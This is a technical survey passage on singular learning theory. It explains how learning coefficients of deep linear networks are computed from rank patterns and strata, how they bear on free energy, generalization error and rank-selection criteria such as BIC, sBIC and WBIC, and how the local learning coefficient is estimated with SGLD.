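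For nonlinear networks, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves that the free energy of a deep ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs, remains bounded when the network has more layers than the true function requires. This resembles the linear case, where surplus layers don't raise λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) finds that λ can decrease with depth in polynomial networks that reuse the same weights. These models have two parameters at any depth, so P/2 stays at 1 even when λ decreases.

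### In what sense a deeper network is simpler

For a fixed B of less than full rank, adding layers can reduce λ, but it shrinks the set of matrices the network can represent only if a new layer is narrower than all the old ones. If all widths are 10, a single matrix and a product of a hundred matrices can represent the same linear maps.

Adding layers changes how λ depends on the map B. With one 10 × 10 matrix, λ = 50 for every B. With a product of ten or more such matrices, λ ranges from 27.5 for the zero matrix to 50 for matrices of full rank, so Bayesian learning with a deep network favours maps of low rank. Low rank is only one kind of simplicity. The identity matrix is easy to describe but has λ = 50, and a rank-one matrix with arbitrary real entries has λ = 32 even though it takes much longer to write down.

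Lau and colleagues also distinguish complexity for a given model from complexity of the task itself. They construct a regression model w⁸ f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f_2(x), with w between 0 and 1, where f_1 is a simple function such as the identity and f_2 is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for f_1 and only 1/16 for f_2, because the loss is much flatter around w = 0 than around w = 1. They note that the coefficient's role in determining which solutions are favoured is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, although they suspect that it extends to training by stochastic gradient descent.

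## Finding the coefficient at a particular set of weights

Aoyagi's theorem gives the smallest local learning coefficient (LLC) on the solution set, but the LLC can be larger at other solutions. The LLC depends on the ranks of the weight matrices and of their partial products, so we can calculate it for a given solution.

### Why the coefficient varies

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, draw the solution set of a network with widths 2-1-1 and B = 0. Here W_1 is a row (a_1, a_2) and W_2 is a single number b. Up to a constant, the loss is b²(a_1² + a_2²). The solutions form the plane b = 0 and the line a_1 = a_2 = 0, which crosses the plane at the origin.

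Near a point of the plane other than the origin, the loss is comparable to b², so the LLC is 1/2. Near a point of the line other than the origin, the loss is comparable to a_1² + a_2², so the LLC is 1. At the origin, the product rule gives the smaller of the two values, 1/2.

Part of this holds for any loss. Every ball around a point where components (pieces of the solution set) meet contains smaller balls around typical points of each of those components. The volume of near-optimal weights in the large ball is at least the volume in any of the smaller ones, so the LLC at the meeting point is at most the smallest LLC at those typical points. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list this among the coefficient's standard properties as lower semicontinuity.

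For some losses, the LLC at a point where components meet is strictly smaller than on any of those components. The function (xy(x + y))² is zero on three lines through the origin and has LLC 1/2 on each line away from the origin. Near the origin, it is at most proportional to the sixth power of the distance, so a disc with radius proportional to ε^(1/6) has loss below ε. The area of that disc is proportional to ε^(1/3), and the LLC at the origin is 1/3. For a product of two matrices, however, the LLC at a meeting point always equals the smallest value among the components that meet there.

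### Six types of solution for widths 2-2-2

Pairs of 2 × 2 matrices with product zero fall into six types, one for each possible pair of ranks. Each type has three equivalent descriptions that are useful in the calculation, and all three extend to deeper networks.

The change-of-basis action extends the substitution by G to every layer, including the input and output. It replaces each W_i with P_i W_i P_(i−1)^(−1), where every P_i is invertible. The orbit of a setting of the weights consists of all the settings that the action can produce from it. For example, every pair of rank-one matrices with product zero lies in the orbit of W_1 = diag(1, 0) and W_2 = diag(0, 1). Like the changes of basis that reduced B to its rank, the action leaves the LLC and its multiplicity unchanged, so both are the same at all solutions in an orbit.

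The rank pattern of a setting lists the ranks of all its partial products. Let R_ij be the rank of W_j ⋯ W_(i+1) for i < j, and let R_ii = d_i. For 2-2-2, the pattern consists of R_01 and R_12 (the ranks of W_1 and W_2), R_02 = 0 and the three widths. The action preserves every R_ij, and two settings with the same pattern lie in the same orbit.

A Kostant partition records the same information as a collection of bars. A bar [i, j] stands for a direction that first appears at layer i, passes through the following matrices and goes no further than layer j. The number of such bars is

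n_ij = R_ij − R_(i,j+1) − R_(i−1,j) + R_(i−1,j+1),

where any term with an index outside the range 0 to L is zero. (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi write m_ij, which is easy to confuse with the multiplicity.) When W_1 and W_2 both have rank one and product zero, there is one bar each of [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 2]. One input direction is lost at W_1 and another at W_2. W_2 carries a hidden direction that receives no input, and the remaining output direction receives nothing at all.

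| Rank of W_1 | Rank of W_2 | Bars | Codimension of the orbit | Codimensions of the components through it | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 × [0,0], 2 × [1,1], 2 × [2,2] | 8 | 3, 4, 4 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | [0,0], [0,1], [1,1], 2 × [2,2] | 5 | 3, 4 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 × [0,0], [1,1], [1,2], [2,2] | 5 | 3, 4 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1 | [0,0], [0,1], [1,2], [2,2] | 3 | 3 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 × [0,1], 2 × [2,2] | 4 | 4 | 2 |
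| 0 | 2 | 2 × [0,0], 2 × [1,2] | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Half the parameter count is 4 in every row. Halving the codimension of the point's own orbit gives the wrong answer in the first three rows. At the origin, for instance, the orbit is a single point, so this method gives 4. The correct value is 3/2, because larger families of solutions pass through the origin.

Block elimination proves the values in the last column. Suppose that B = 0 and that W_1 has rank k and W_2 has rank l. The invertible k × k block of W_1 turns k columns of W_2 into separate coordinates, and the invertible l × l block in what remains of W_2 does the same for l rows of what remains of W_1. These coordinates contribute kΔ_2 + l(Δ_0 − k) squares to the loss. The rest is a smaller network at its origin, where the LLC equals the global coefficient. Hence

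LLC = [kΔ_2 + lΔ_0 − kl]/2 + λ_0(Δ_0 − k, Δ_1 − k − l, Δ_2 − l).

When W_1 has rank 1 and W_2 = 0, the formula gives 1 + λ_0(1, 1, 2) = 3/2. It covers every reduced-rank regression, but for nonzero B we subtract r from both ranks and add r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2.

There are ten Kostant partitions for widths 2-2-2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give these six as the complete list, which omits the four with a nonzero product.

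### The procedure for equal widths

For a network of any depth whose layers all have width d, Hitchcock and Hoogland state the following procedure.

1. Compute the ranks R_ij of all partial products at the given weights.
2. Find every maximal rank pattern above this one. Such a pattern S has S_ii = d, S_0L = r, no negative bar counts and S_ij ≥ R_ij everywhere, and no entry can rise further without breaking one of these conditions or lowering another entry. Each maximal pattern corresponds to one component through the point.
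3. Convert each maximal pattern into bar counts and compute its codimension, Σ n_(i−1,j−1) n_uv, over all indices with 1 ≤ i ≤ u ≤ j ≤ v ≤ L.
4. Take the smallest of these codimensions, add r(2d − r) and divide by 2.

The sum in step 3 counts the pairs of bars in which one bar starts and ends later than the other and either overlaps it or begins at the layer right after it ends. When both matrices of the 2-2-2 network have rank one, three pairs qualify: [0,0] with [1,2], [0,1] with [1,2], and [0,1] with [2,2], so the codimension is 3.

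Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's corollary on components has "minimal" where their ordering requires "maximal". Taken literally, the corollary would select the origin of the 2-2-2 network and give an LLC of 4.

The procedure has not been fully proved for three or more matrices. Hitchcock and Hoogland state it as a theorem without proof. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove only the global equality between λ and half the codimension, and write that they expect the local equality to hold. However, the procedure never gives too small a value, because half the codimension of any component through a point is an upper bound on the LLC there.

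A lower bound comes from the Jacobian of the product. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, describe the changes in the product that small changes in the weights produce. A change in W_i can only reach the column space of W_L ⋯ W_(i+1) and the row space of W_(i−1) ⋯ W_1. Counting dimensions gives the Jacobian's rank,

J = Σ (C_i − C_(i−1)) R_(0,i−1),

where i runs from 1 to L, C_i = R_iL for i ≥ 1, and C_0 = 0. The loss is at least comparable to a sum of J separate squares, so the LLC is at least J/2. If J/2 equals the result of the procedure, the result is proved for that point. With equal widths this happens at every point whose own pattern is maximal.

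### Why the search becomes too large

Hitchcock and Hoogland find the maximal patterns by integer optimization. They maximize the sum of the entries, then require the next solution to exceed the one just found in at least one entry, and continue until no solution is left. Each problem can take exponential time, but they report that the main obstacle is the number of maximal patterns. They therefore use this method only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

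Each maximal pattern corresponds to one choice of the numbers e_1, …, e_L from the picture of loose blocks, where e_i directions are lost at W_i. With equal widths, these numbers sum to δ = d − r, so there are C(δ + L − 1, L − 1) maximal patterns. For width 10 and B = 0, that is 11 patterns for two matrices, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. At the origin, all of these maximal patterns lie above the given pattern.

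The same numbers give a shorter calculation. The codimension of the component is (δ² + Σ e_i²)/2, so the procedure's result equals

LLC = r(2d − r)/2 + (δ² + min Σ e_i²)/4,

where the minimum is over choices that satisfy

e_(i+1) + … + e_j ≤ d − R_ij for all i < j.

The constraints express the fact that a small change in the weights can raise the rank of a partial product but can't lower it. If the running totals e_1 + … + e_i are taken as the unknowns, each constraint bounds the difference between two of them, and the function to minimize is convex. Standard network-flow methods can solve this problem without listing the maximal patterns.

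The ranks of the individual matrices are not enough. Consider three 4 × 4 matrices with ranks 3, 3 and 1, where W_3 W_2 = 0. The product W_2 W_1 can have rank 3 or rank 2:

- If its rank is 3, then e_1 + e_2 ≤ 1, so at least three directions have to be lost at W_3. The best choices are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and the LLC is (16 + 10)/4 = 6.5.
- If its rank is 2, the choice (1, 1, 2) is also allowed, and the LLC is (16 + 6)/4 = 5.5.

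Both values are proved. The upper bound is exact because 5.5 is the global coefficient. At the other point, block elimination leaves 12 separate squares and the square of a product of two scalars, so the coefficient is 6 + 1/2 = 6.5, with multiplicity 2.

### Widths 10-10-10

For two 10 × 10 matrices with product zero, P/2 is 100 and there are 66 types of solution. The LLC depends only on the larger of the two ranks:

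| Larger of the two ranks | Number of types | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 36 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 38 |
| 7 | 8 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 42 |
| 9 | 4 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 |

For example, if W_1 has rank 7, at most three directions can be lost at W_1, so at least seven are lost at W_2. The LLC is then (100 + 9 + 49)/4 = 39.5. If W_1 is invertible, all ten directions are lost at W_2, so W_2 must be zero and the LLC is (100 + 100)/4 = 50.

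No solution has an LLC above 50. The solution set of any deep linear network is defined by d_0 d_L equations, one for each entry of the product, so no component has codimension greater than d_0 d_L. With equal widths, the LLC equals d_0 d_L/2 wherever at most one of the matrices is singular. Near such a point, the network behaves like ordinary linear regression.

Applying the table to numerical weights requires care when some singular values are small. Suppose W_2 = 0 and W_1 is invertible with smallest singular value 0.01. The LLC is exactly 50, but setting that singular value to zero moves the weights by only 0.01, to a solution with LLC 45.5. The value 50 therefore describes only balls of radius less than 0.01, and a method that samples a wider region can correctly find a smaller exponent.

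### How the pieces fit together

*The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks* (Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, 2024) divides the solution set into strata. A stratum consists of all the solutions for one matrix B that share a rank pattern. When B = 0, each stratum is a whole orbit. For other B, an orbit also contains solutions for other matrices of the same rank, and the stratum is the part of the orbit where the weight matrices multiply to B. Every stratum is a smooth manifold, though it can be disconnected.

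Their 2026 paper determines which strata border on which. If one point of a stratum is a limit of points from another stratum, then all its points are. This happens exactly when every rank in the first stratum's pattern is at most the corresponding rank in the second's. This rule is why step 2 of the procedure can find the components through a point by comparing ranks alone. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi credit the corresponding rule for orbits to Abeasis and Del Fra (1980).

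The stratum where all partial products have rank r, the lowest possible value, lies in the closure of every other stratum. By semicontinuity, no other solution has a smaller LLC, so the LLC on this stratum is the global coefficient λ. This argument holds for any widths and depth. The multiplicity at these points can be 1, as it is for widths 2-2-2 and 10-10-10 with B = 0, although Hitchcock and Hoogland state that it is greater than 1.

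The strata can also separate points that have the same LLC. For a chain of three single weights with product zero, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya find seven strata: the origin, the three axes without the origin, and the three coordinate planes without the axes. The LLC is 1/2 on all seven, but the multiplicity equals the number of zero weights, so it is 3 at the origin, 2 on the axes and 1 on the planes.

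Their largest worked example has widths 4-6-5 and true rank 1, with 54 weights and 17 strata. Three strata are maximal:

| Rank of W_1 | Rank of W_2 | Dimension | Codimension | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 34 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 34 | 20 | 10 |

The 12 strata where W_1 has rank at most 3 and W_2 has rank at most 4 all have LLC 9.5, because the largest stratum has points arbitrarily close to every point in them. The other five have LLC 10. One of these, where W_1 has rank 1 and W_2 has rank 5, has dimension 31. Half its codimension is 11.5, but its LLC is 10 because an arbitrarily small change in W_1 can raise the rank of W_1 to 2 and reach a stratum of dimension 34.

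Shewchuk and Bhattacharya describe such steps as barcode moves. A connecting move joins two bars when one begins at the layer after the other ends. A swapping move exchanges the endpoints of two overlapping bars, which produces one longer bar and one shorter one. We can get from any stratum to any stratum above it by a sequence of these moves.

The formula for an orbit's codimension counts exactly the pairs of bars that allow a move, including moves that would change the rank of the whole product and so leave the solution set. A move that stays on the solution set never lowers the LLC, since it can only reduce the number of components that pass through the point. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya speculate that moving a network to an equivalent one with longer bars might make it easier to train by gradient descent.

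## Predicting generalization error and choosing the rank

Bayesian methods average over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one, so they depend on the global coefficient λ and its multiplicity m. λ, m and the number of samples n determine the leading terms of the free energy, which statisticians use to compare models. λ also gives the average error on new data.

### Free energy and generalization error

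The marginal likelihood Z_n is the probability density of n observations under a model, averaged over the prior distribution of the weights. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, so a lower free energy means more support from the data. Let S_n be the average negative log-likelihood of the observations at an optimal setting of the weights. Then

F_n = n S_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random remainder.

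The middle terms come from the volume law. If the expected excess loss replaces the excess loss on the sample, Z_n becomes e^(−n S_n) times ∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε). Substituting the volume law and t = nε turns the integral into a constant times

n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−t) dt,

and minus its logarithm gives the terms in λ and m. Watanabe points out in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that using the expected loss changes F_n only by a bounded amount.

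Drton and Plummer checked the law by simulation on a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters. They computed the marginal likelihood for 200 samples of each size, with sizes from 50 to 100, and plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the true likelihood, against log n. The slope should be −2λ. It was −2.98 for data from a two-part mixture, close to the predicted −3, and −1.62 for data from a single normal distribution, close to the predicted −1.5. Using the parameter count instead would give −3 in both cases.

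The generalization error follows from the free energy because Z_(n+1)/Z_n is the density that the Bayesian prediction assigns to the next observation. The average error, measured as log loss in excess of the true distribution's, is therefore the average increase in F_n beyond the part due to S_n:

λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

This subtraction is only heuristic, since the bounded remainder could also change with n, but Watanabe proved the same law. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the law gives an average squared prediction error of about 2σ²λ/n. Ordinary linear regression has λ = d_0 d_2/2, which gives the classical value σ² d_0 d_2/n.

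Suzuki and colleagues describe λ as half the effective number of parameters. By this measure, a 5-5-5 network with true rank 1 has 21 effective parameters out of 50, and linear regression with the same inputs and outputs has 25.

### Five inputs, five outputs and true rank 1

Suppose that B has rank 1 and we want to choose the number of hidden units from 300 samples. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the free energy by the smallest loss on the sample plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. For reduced-rank regression, statisticians usually take d to be the dimension of the set of matrices of rank d_1, which is d_1(10 − d_1) here. The table compares this penalty with λ log n − (m − 1) log log n:

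| Hidden units d_1 | λ | m | Half the dimension | Free-energy penalty | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 8 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 10.5 | 45.6 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 2 | 12 | 52.4 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 59.9 | 71.3 |

The penalties are equal at the true rank, but above it BIC's is 10 to 16 too large. If the second singular value of B is zero, the excess is harmless because it only strengthens the preference for the correct model. If the second singular value is small but nonzero, the true rank is 2, but 300 samples may look almost as if it were 1, and the excess penalty makes BIC too likely to leave out the second hidden unit. Drton and Plummer use the values of λ to explain why BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small in simulation studies.

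We can't simply replace BIC's penalty with the one from λ, because λ depends on the unknown rank r. Suppose a second hidden unit raises the maximum log-likelihood by 15. If we assume r = 1, the penalty rises by 9.7, so we select two hidden units. If we assume r = 2, the penalty rises by 20, so we select one. Assuming either rank therefore leads us to choose the other.

Watanabe describes an earlier two-step method, also due to Drton. It picks a rank with BIC, treats that rank as the true one, chooses again using λ, and repeats until the rank stops changing. In this example, it would alternate between ranks 1 and 2 forever.

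### Averaging over candidate ranks

Drton and Plummer's criterion, sBIC, averages over the possible true ranks. Let λ_ij and m_ij be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of a model with i hidden units when the true rank is j. For each j up to i, the approximate marginal likelihood is

L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij).

The criterion's estimate L_i for model i is a weighted average of the L_ij. The natural weight for L_ij is the posterior probability of model j, but this depends on the marginal likelihoods we are trying to find. Drton and Plummer therefore use the estimates L_j as weights, assuming equal prior probabilities for the models. The average for the smallest model has only one term, and each larger model then requires solving one quadratic equation, which has exactly one positive solution. Drton and Plummer state that these equations are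 a heuristic and do not follow from the theory.

Averaging over the posterior within model i alone would just give BIC again, because that posterior gives probability zero to matrices of rank below i.

In the example, let x be L_2/L_1, with only ranks 1 and 2 as candidates. A log-likelihood gain of 15 gives L_21/L_1 = 207 and L_22/L_1 = 0.007. Averaging these with weights 1 and x gives

x = (207 + 0.007x) / (1 + x),

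so x ≈ 13.9. sBIC therefore favours two hidden units by about 14 to 1, while BIC favours one by about 140 to 1. Noise is an unlikely source of such a gain. If r = 1, even fitting all 16 remaining dimensions of the matrix would raise the log-likelihood by only 8 on average.

Under mild assumptions, sBIC selects the smallest correct model with probability tending to 1. BIC also has this property, and sBIC would keep it if its coefficients were replaced by other numbers in the same order, so the property is not evidence that the coefficients are right. The stronger result is that sBIC differs from the log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount, which is not true in general of BIC for models larger than necessary.

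### The sBIC experiment

Drton and Plummer tested rank selection with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and true rank 5. The nonzero singular values of B were 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the singular vectors were random, and the inputs and noise had unit variance. They ran 200 simulations at each sample size.

With 300 samples, sBIC found the true rank of 5 in the vast majority of runs, while BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With 1,000 samples, each was wrong in only two runs, where sBIC chose rank 6 and BIC chose rank 4.

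A rough calculation explains these results. At n = 300, the fifth singular value raises the log-likelihood by about 300 × 0.4²/2 = 24, and fitting noise adds about 8. BIC rejects the fifth hidden unit because it increases the penalty by 46. sBIC takes into account that if the true rank were 4, the fifth unit would raise λ only from 42 to 45, a penalty of 17. The fourth singular value contributes about 63 against a BIC penalty of 51, close enough that random variation makes BIC stop at rank 3 in some runs. At n = 1,000, the gain from the fifth singular value is about 88 and BIC's penalty is 55, so BIC and sBIC usually agree.

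sBIC therefore has an advantage at intermediate sample sizes, where the weakest singular values are detectable but do not yet improve the fit enough to outweigh BIC's penalty. The experiment used singular values that produce this situation.

### Estimating the free energy from one posterior

Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, does not require λ. It averages the total loss on the sample over a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood has exponent β = 1/log n instead of 1. This flattens the posterior, so that it extends further from the best weights. Near the solutions, the excess loss ε then has a density roughly proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε), whose mean is λ/(nβ). The average total loss is therefore about

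n S_n + λ/β = n S_n + λ log n,

which matches the first two terms of the free energy. WBIC does not reproduce the log log n term. For some singular models it also has a random error that grows like the square root of log n, but Watanabe states that this error vanishes for reduced-rank regression.

The experiment behind the estimates of λ quoted earlier (6 inputs, 6 outputs and true rank 3) also tested rank selection, using 100 data sets of 500 samples. For each model, Watanabe discarded the first 50,000 steps of a Metropolis sampler and then kept 2,000 settings of the weights, one every 100 steps. WBIC chose rank 3 all 100 times. The average increases over its value at rank 3 were:

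| Hidden units | Increase in WBIC | Standard deviation | Increase in λ log n | Increase in BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 24.9 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 21.8 | 28.0 |

The increases fall below the predictions from both λ and BIC, but are closer to those from λ. Watanabe attributes the similar shortfall in the estimates of λ to terms of smaller order than log n.

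The perfect score is less informative because the task was easy. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and inputs of standard deviation 3, a model with two hidden units had a WBIC about 3,000 higher than that of the correct model. In Drton and Plummer's harder experiment, WBIC's choices varied more than those of the other two criteria. They used default priors and 10,000 sampling steps, and they note that tuning the priors could improve the result.

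The prior can affect WBIC's accuracy even in simple regular models. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) compares WBIC with the exact marginal likelihood of a normal model. It finds that the two agree well at fairly small n when the prior carries about as much information as one observation, but differ starkly when the prior mean is badly wrong.

*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) replaces the exact λ_ij in sBIC with estimates obtained by sampling and calls the result WsBIC. In 200 reduced-rank simulations at each of n = 10, 20 and 50, WsBIC performed about as well as sBIC, and both outperformed WBIC. WsBIC is useful for models without an explicit formula for λ_ij, where the original sBIC is unavailable.

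Liu and Suzuki compare WBIC with their own criterion, LS, on their 3-3-4 example with true rank 3. The two differ by a nearly constant amount, but only WBIC changes with the choice of temperature.

A small λ reduces prediction error but makes the true rank harder to identify. In the example with five inputs and outputs, a second hidden unit that is not needed to represent B adds only 2/n to the prediction error. The penalty for including this unit is also small, so it is easier to select by mistake. When the main aim is to identify a true model of finite size, Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior, which vanishes at singular points and makes λ at least P/2. He advises against it when no finite model is exactly right.

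### Maximum likelihood and approximate Bayesian methods

The λ/n law applies to Bayesian prediction with the full posterior. A network fitted by maximum likelihood can have a much larger error. *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* (Fukumizu, 1999) shows that when a network's single hidden layer is larger than the true function requires, the expected error exceeds the value from the usual asymptotic theory and depends on the true rank.

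The smallest case with two inputs and two outputs shows why. The network has widths 2-1-2, B = 0, and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. The least-squares estimate of B is then pure noise, approximately σ/√n times a 2 × 2 matrix of independent standard normal entries. The maximum-likelihood network keeps the component with the larger singular value. For the standard normal matrix, the square of that value averages (4 + π)/2 ≈ 3.57, and half of this gives an error of 1.79/n. The usual theory would predict 1.5/n, because the matrices of rank 1 form a set of dimension 3. The Bayesian error is about 1/n, because λ = 1.

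If B has rank 1 instead, all three values are 1.5/n. Lowering the true rank to zero therefore reduces the Bayesian error but increases the maximum-likelihood error. The maximum-likelihood estimate fits the direction in which the noise happens to be strongest, while the posterior spreads over many directions and over weights close to zero.

Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, also reports strong overtraining when gradient descent trains a network with surplus hidden units. The error on new data rose as training continued, both in linear networks and in multilayer perceptrons, which have nonlinear units.

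Variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, also changes the coefficient. A common choice treats W_1 and W_2 as independent. The resulting free energy is an upper bound on F_n, and its coefficient of log n can exceed λ. In the 5-3-5 network with B = 0, for example, the largest families of solutions have W_1 of rank 1 or 2, and W_2 must vanish on the image of W_1. If the two matrices are independent, this image can't vary together with W_2. Fixing the image reduces the dimension of the family by two, which raises the coefficient from 13/2 to 15/2.

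Neither number necessarily gives the generalization error of variational Bayes, because the derivation of λ/n used the exact ratio Z_(n+1)/Z_n, and the approximate free energies are not related to the predictions in the same way.

Nakajima and Watanabe, in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach*, study a different shortcut, an empirical Bayes method that treats some of the weights as hyperparameters. They prove that for linear networks with one hidden layer, this method is asymptotically equivalent to a positive-part James–Stein estimator, which shrinks estimates towards zero and sets the weakest ones exactly to zero. In typical cases its error behaves like that of full Bayesian estimation, so a method can avoid much of the computation that sampling requires without overfitting the way maximum likelihood does.

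### The remark about double descent

Aoyagi uses λ to explain double descent, meaning by this a joint decrease in training and generalization error. The term usually refers to a more specific pattern, including in the work by Nakkiran and colleagues that Aoyagi cites. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again.

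Aoyagi argues that if λ decreases as layers are added, so does λ log n, the leading term of the divergence between the true distribution of the sample and the model's prediction. Adding layers produces no peak in this term, because λ never increases with depth. Widening a network with two weight matrices produces none either, because λ then never decreases. λ also does not determine the training error. In regular models, the average training error is as far below the optimum as the generalization error is above it, but this does not hold in singular models.

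Sample size is another difficulty, because the law λ/n holds for a fixed network as n grows, whereas double descent peaks when the number of parameters is comparable to n.

For deep networks, the expansion can fail even with far more samples than parameters. For example, 100 matrices of size 10 × 10 with B = 0 give λ = 27.5, m = 901 and P = 10,000. With a million samples, λ log n is about 380, but (m − 1) log log n is about 2,363. These two terms alone would make the divergence about −1,983. A divergence can't be negative, so the bounded remainder must be at least about 1,983, and we learn little about such a network at that sample size by comparing λ alone.

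Other work derives a form of double descent in linear models as training time increases, rather than model size. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) summarizes two such analyses. Pezeshki and colleagues trace the effect to differences in learning speed, since a model learns features with larger variance sooner. Stephenson and a co-author show that label noise combined with different learning speeds can also cause it. Both explanations depend on how the weights change during training, which λ does not describe.

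## Building networks with known coefficients to test an estimator

Mathematicians have no formula for the LLC of most nonlinear networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights around a trained solution. Deep linear networks let us check these estimates because we can calculate the correct value. An estimator measures the LLC at the weights where it starts, so the correct value has to be calculated at those weights too. Aoyagi's theorem gives the smallest LLC on the solution set, which may be lower.

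### The estimator

WBIC averages the loss over a tempered posterior for the whole model. Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a chosen solution w*. Let L_n(w) be the average loss on n samples. The estimator draws weights from the density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β = 1/log n,

and then computes

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*)].

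The difference in brackets is the average rise in loss when the weights move away from w*. The derivation of WBIC shows that this rise is about λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives the exponent λ. The small β makes the rise large compared with random differences between the sample loss and the expected loss. The loss can be multiplied by a constant if the sampler and the final formula both use the rescaled loss, since this is equivalent to changing β.

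Small errors in the baseline L_n(w*) cause large errors in the estimate because the estimator multiplies them by nβ. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the baseline shifts the estimate by 72. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute the baseline from a single minibatch of 500 samples, so nβ also multiplies that minibatch's sampling noise.

The term with γ is a Gaussian pull towards w*. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC, which would be awkward to enforce during sampling. Suppose that the loss grows like h u² in some direction u. Without the pull, this direction would contribute 1/2 to the estimate. With the pull, it contributes

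(1/2) / (1 + γ/(2nβh)),

so a strong pull makes the estimate too low. In a direction that does not affect the loss, only the pull holds the weights back, and they spread with standard deviation 1/√γ. A weak pull therefore lets the sampler wander to other solutions, where the LLC may be smaller. With γ = 1 and a million samples, the loss in each contribution is below 1% for any h above 0.0007. But weights in flat directions can then move by about 1, which is far more than the typical size of a single weight in a wide network.

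To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use SGLD. Each step changes w by

−(ε/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × standard normal noise,

where L_B is the loss on a minibatch and ε is the step size. This is a step of ordinary gradient training with two extra terms. The minibatch losses computed along the way also supply the average in the estimator, so a draw costs roughly as much as a training step.

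### Why it needs an outside check

Each of these simplifications weakens the theoretical guarantee. By Watanabe's theorem, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if the weights stay in a compact region where no solution has a smaller LLC than w*, but the Gaussian pull does not confine them to such a region. Lau and colleagues argue that the localized WBIC still has the same leading terms as the localized free energy, but only conjecture that, for suitable γ, the coefficient of log n in both is the LLC.

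Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a separate difficulty with the sampler: the standard convergence theorems for SGLD limit how fast the gradient can grow, usually to a linear rate. With L weight matrices, the loss has degree 2L, so the gradient grows faster than linearly whenever L is at least 2. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2011) under which the full-data version of the sampler then diverges.

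The network with two weights shows how this happens. Its loss is (ab)². If a = b = w, one step without the noise and the pull multiplies both weights by 1 − εnβw². When w² is larger than 2/(εnβ), this factor is below −1, and the weights grow in magnitude at every step. A smaller ε raises the threshold, but the noise can still carry the weights past it in a long enough run.

Furman and Lau tested the effect of minibatches by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses gradients from the full dataset and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. On a ReLU network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and 10 outputs, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and SGLD needed much less computation on the large ones. This suggests that minibatches add little error, but the estimates could still be wrong.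 Both samplers started from the same weights with the same step size, and two samplers that explore too slowly can produce the same underestimate.

### Earlier estimators and their test cases

Before the local version existed, statisticians estimated the global coefficient with samplers that process the full dataset at every step. Watanabe obtained the estimates for reduced-rank regression quoted earlier by comparing average losses at two temperatures. Toru Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* instead uses the variance of the total loss under the tempered posterior. Near the solutions, this variance is about λ/β², so multiplying it by β² gives an estimate of λ without needing a baseline. The variance of the estimate falls only like 1/log n as the dataset size n grows, so averaging over many simulated datasets reduces the random error much faster than enlarging one dataset.

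Imai tried the method on three models:

- **A mixture of two normal distributions**, with data from a single one, where λ = 3/4. Over 1,000 simulations, the average estimate was 0.835 for 50 samples and 0.764 for 1,000.
- **Mixtures of binomial distributions**, where only upper bounds on λ were available for comparison. Most estimates fell between a loose bound and a tighter one.
- **Reduced-rank regression**, with 1 to 5 hidden units and every possible nonzero true rank. The exact values match a network with 6 inputs and 6 outputs, and all 15 estimates were within 0.35 of them.

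The regression results also reveal an effect of the multiplicity. Using the full volume law, including its logarithm, lowers the expected estimate to about

λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

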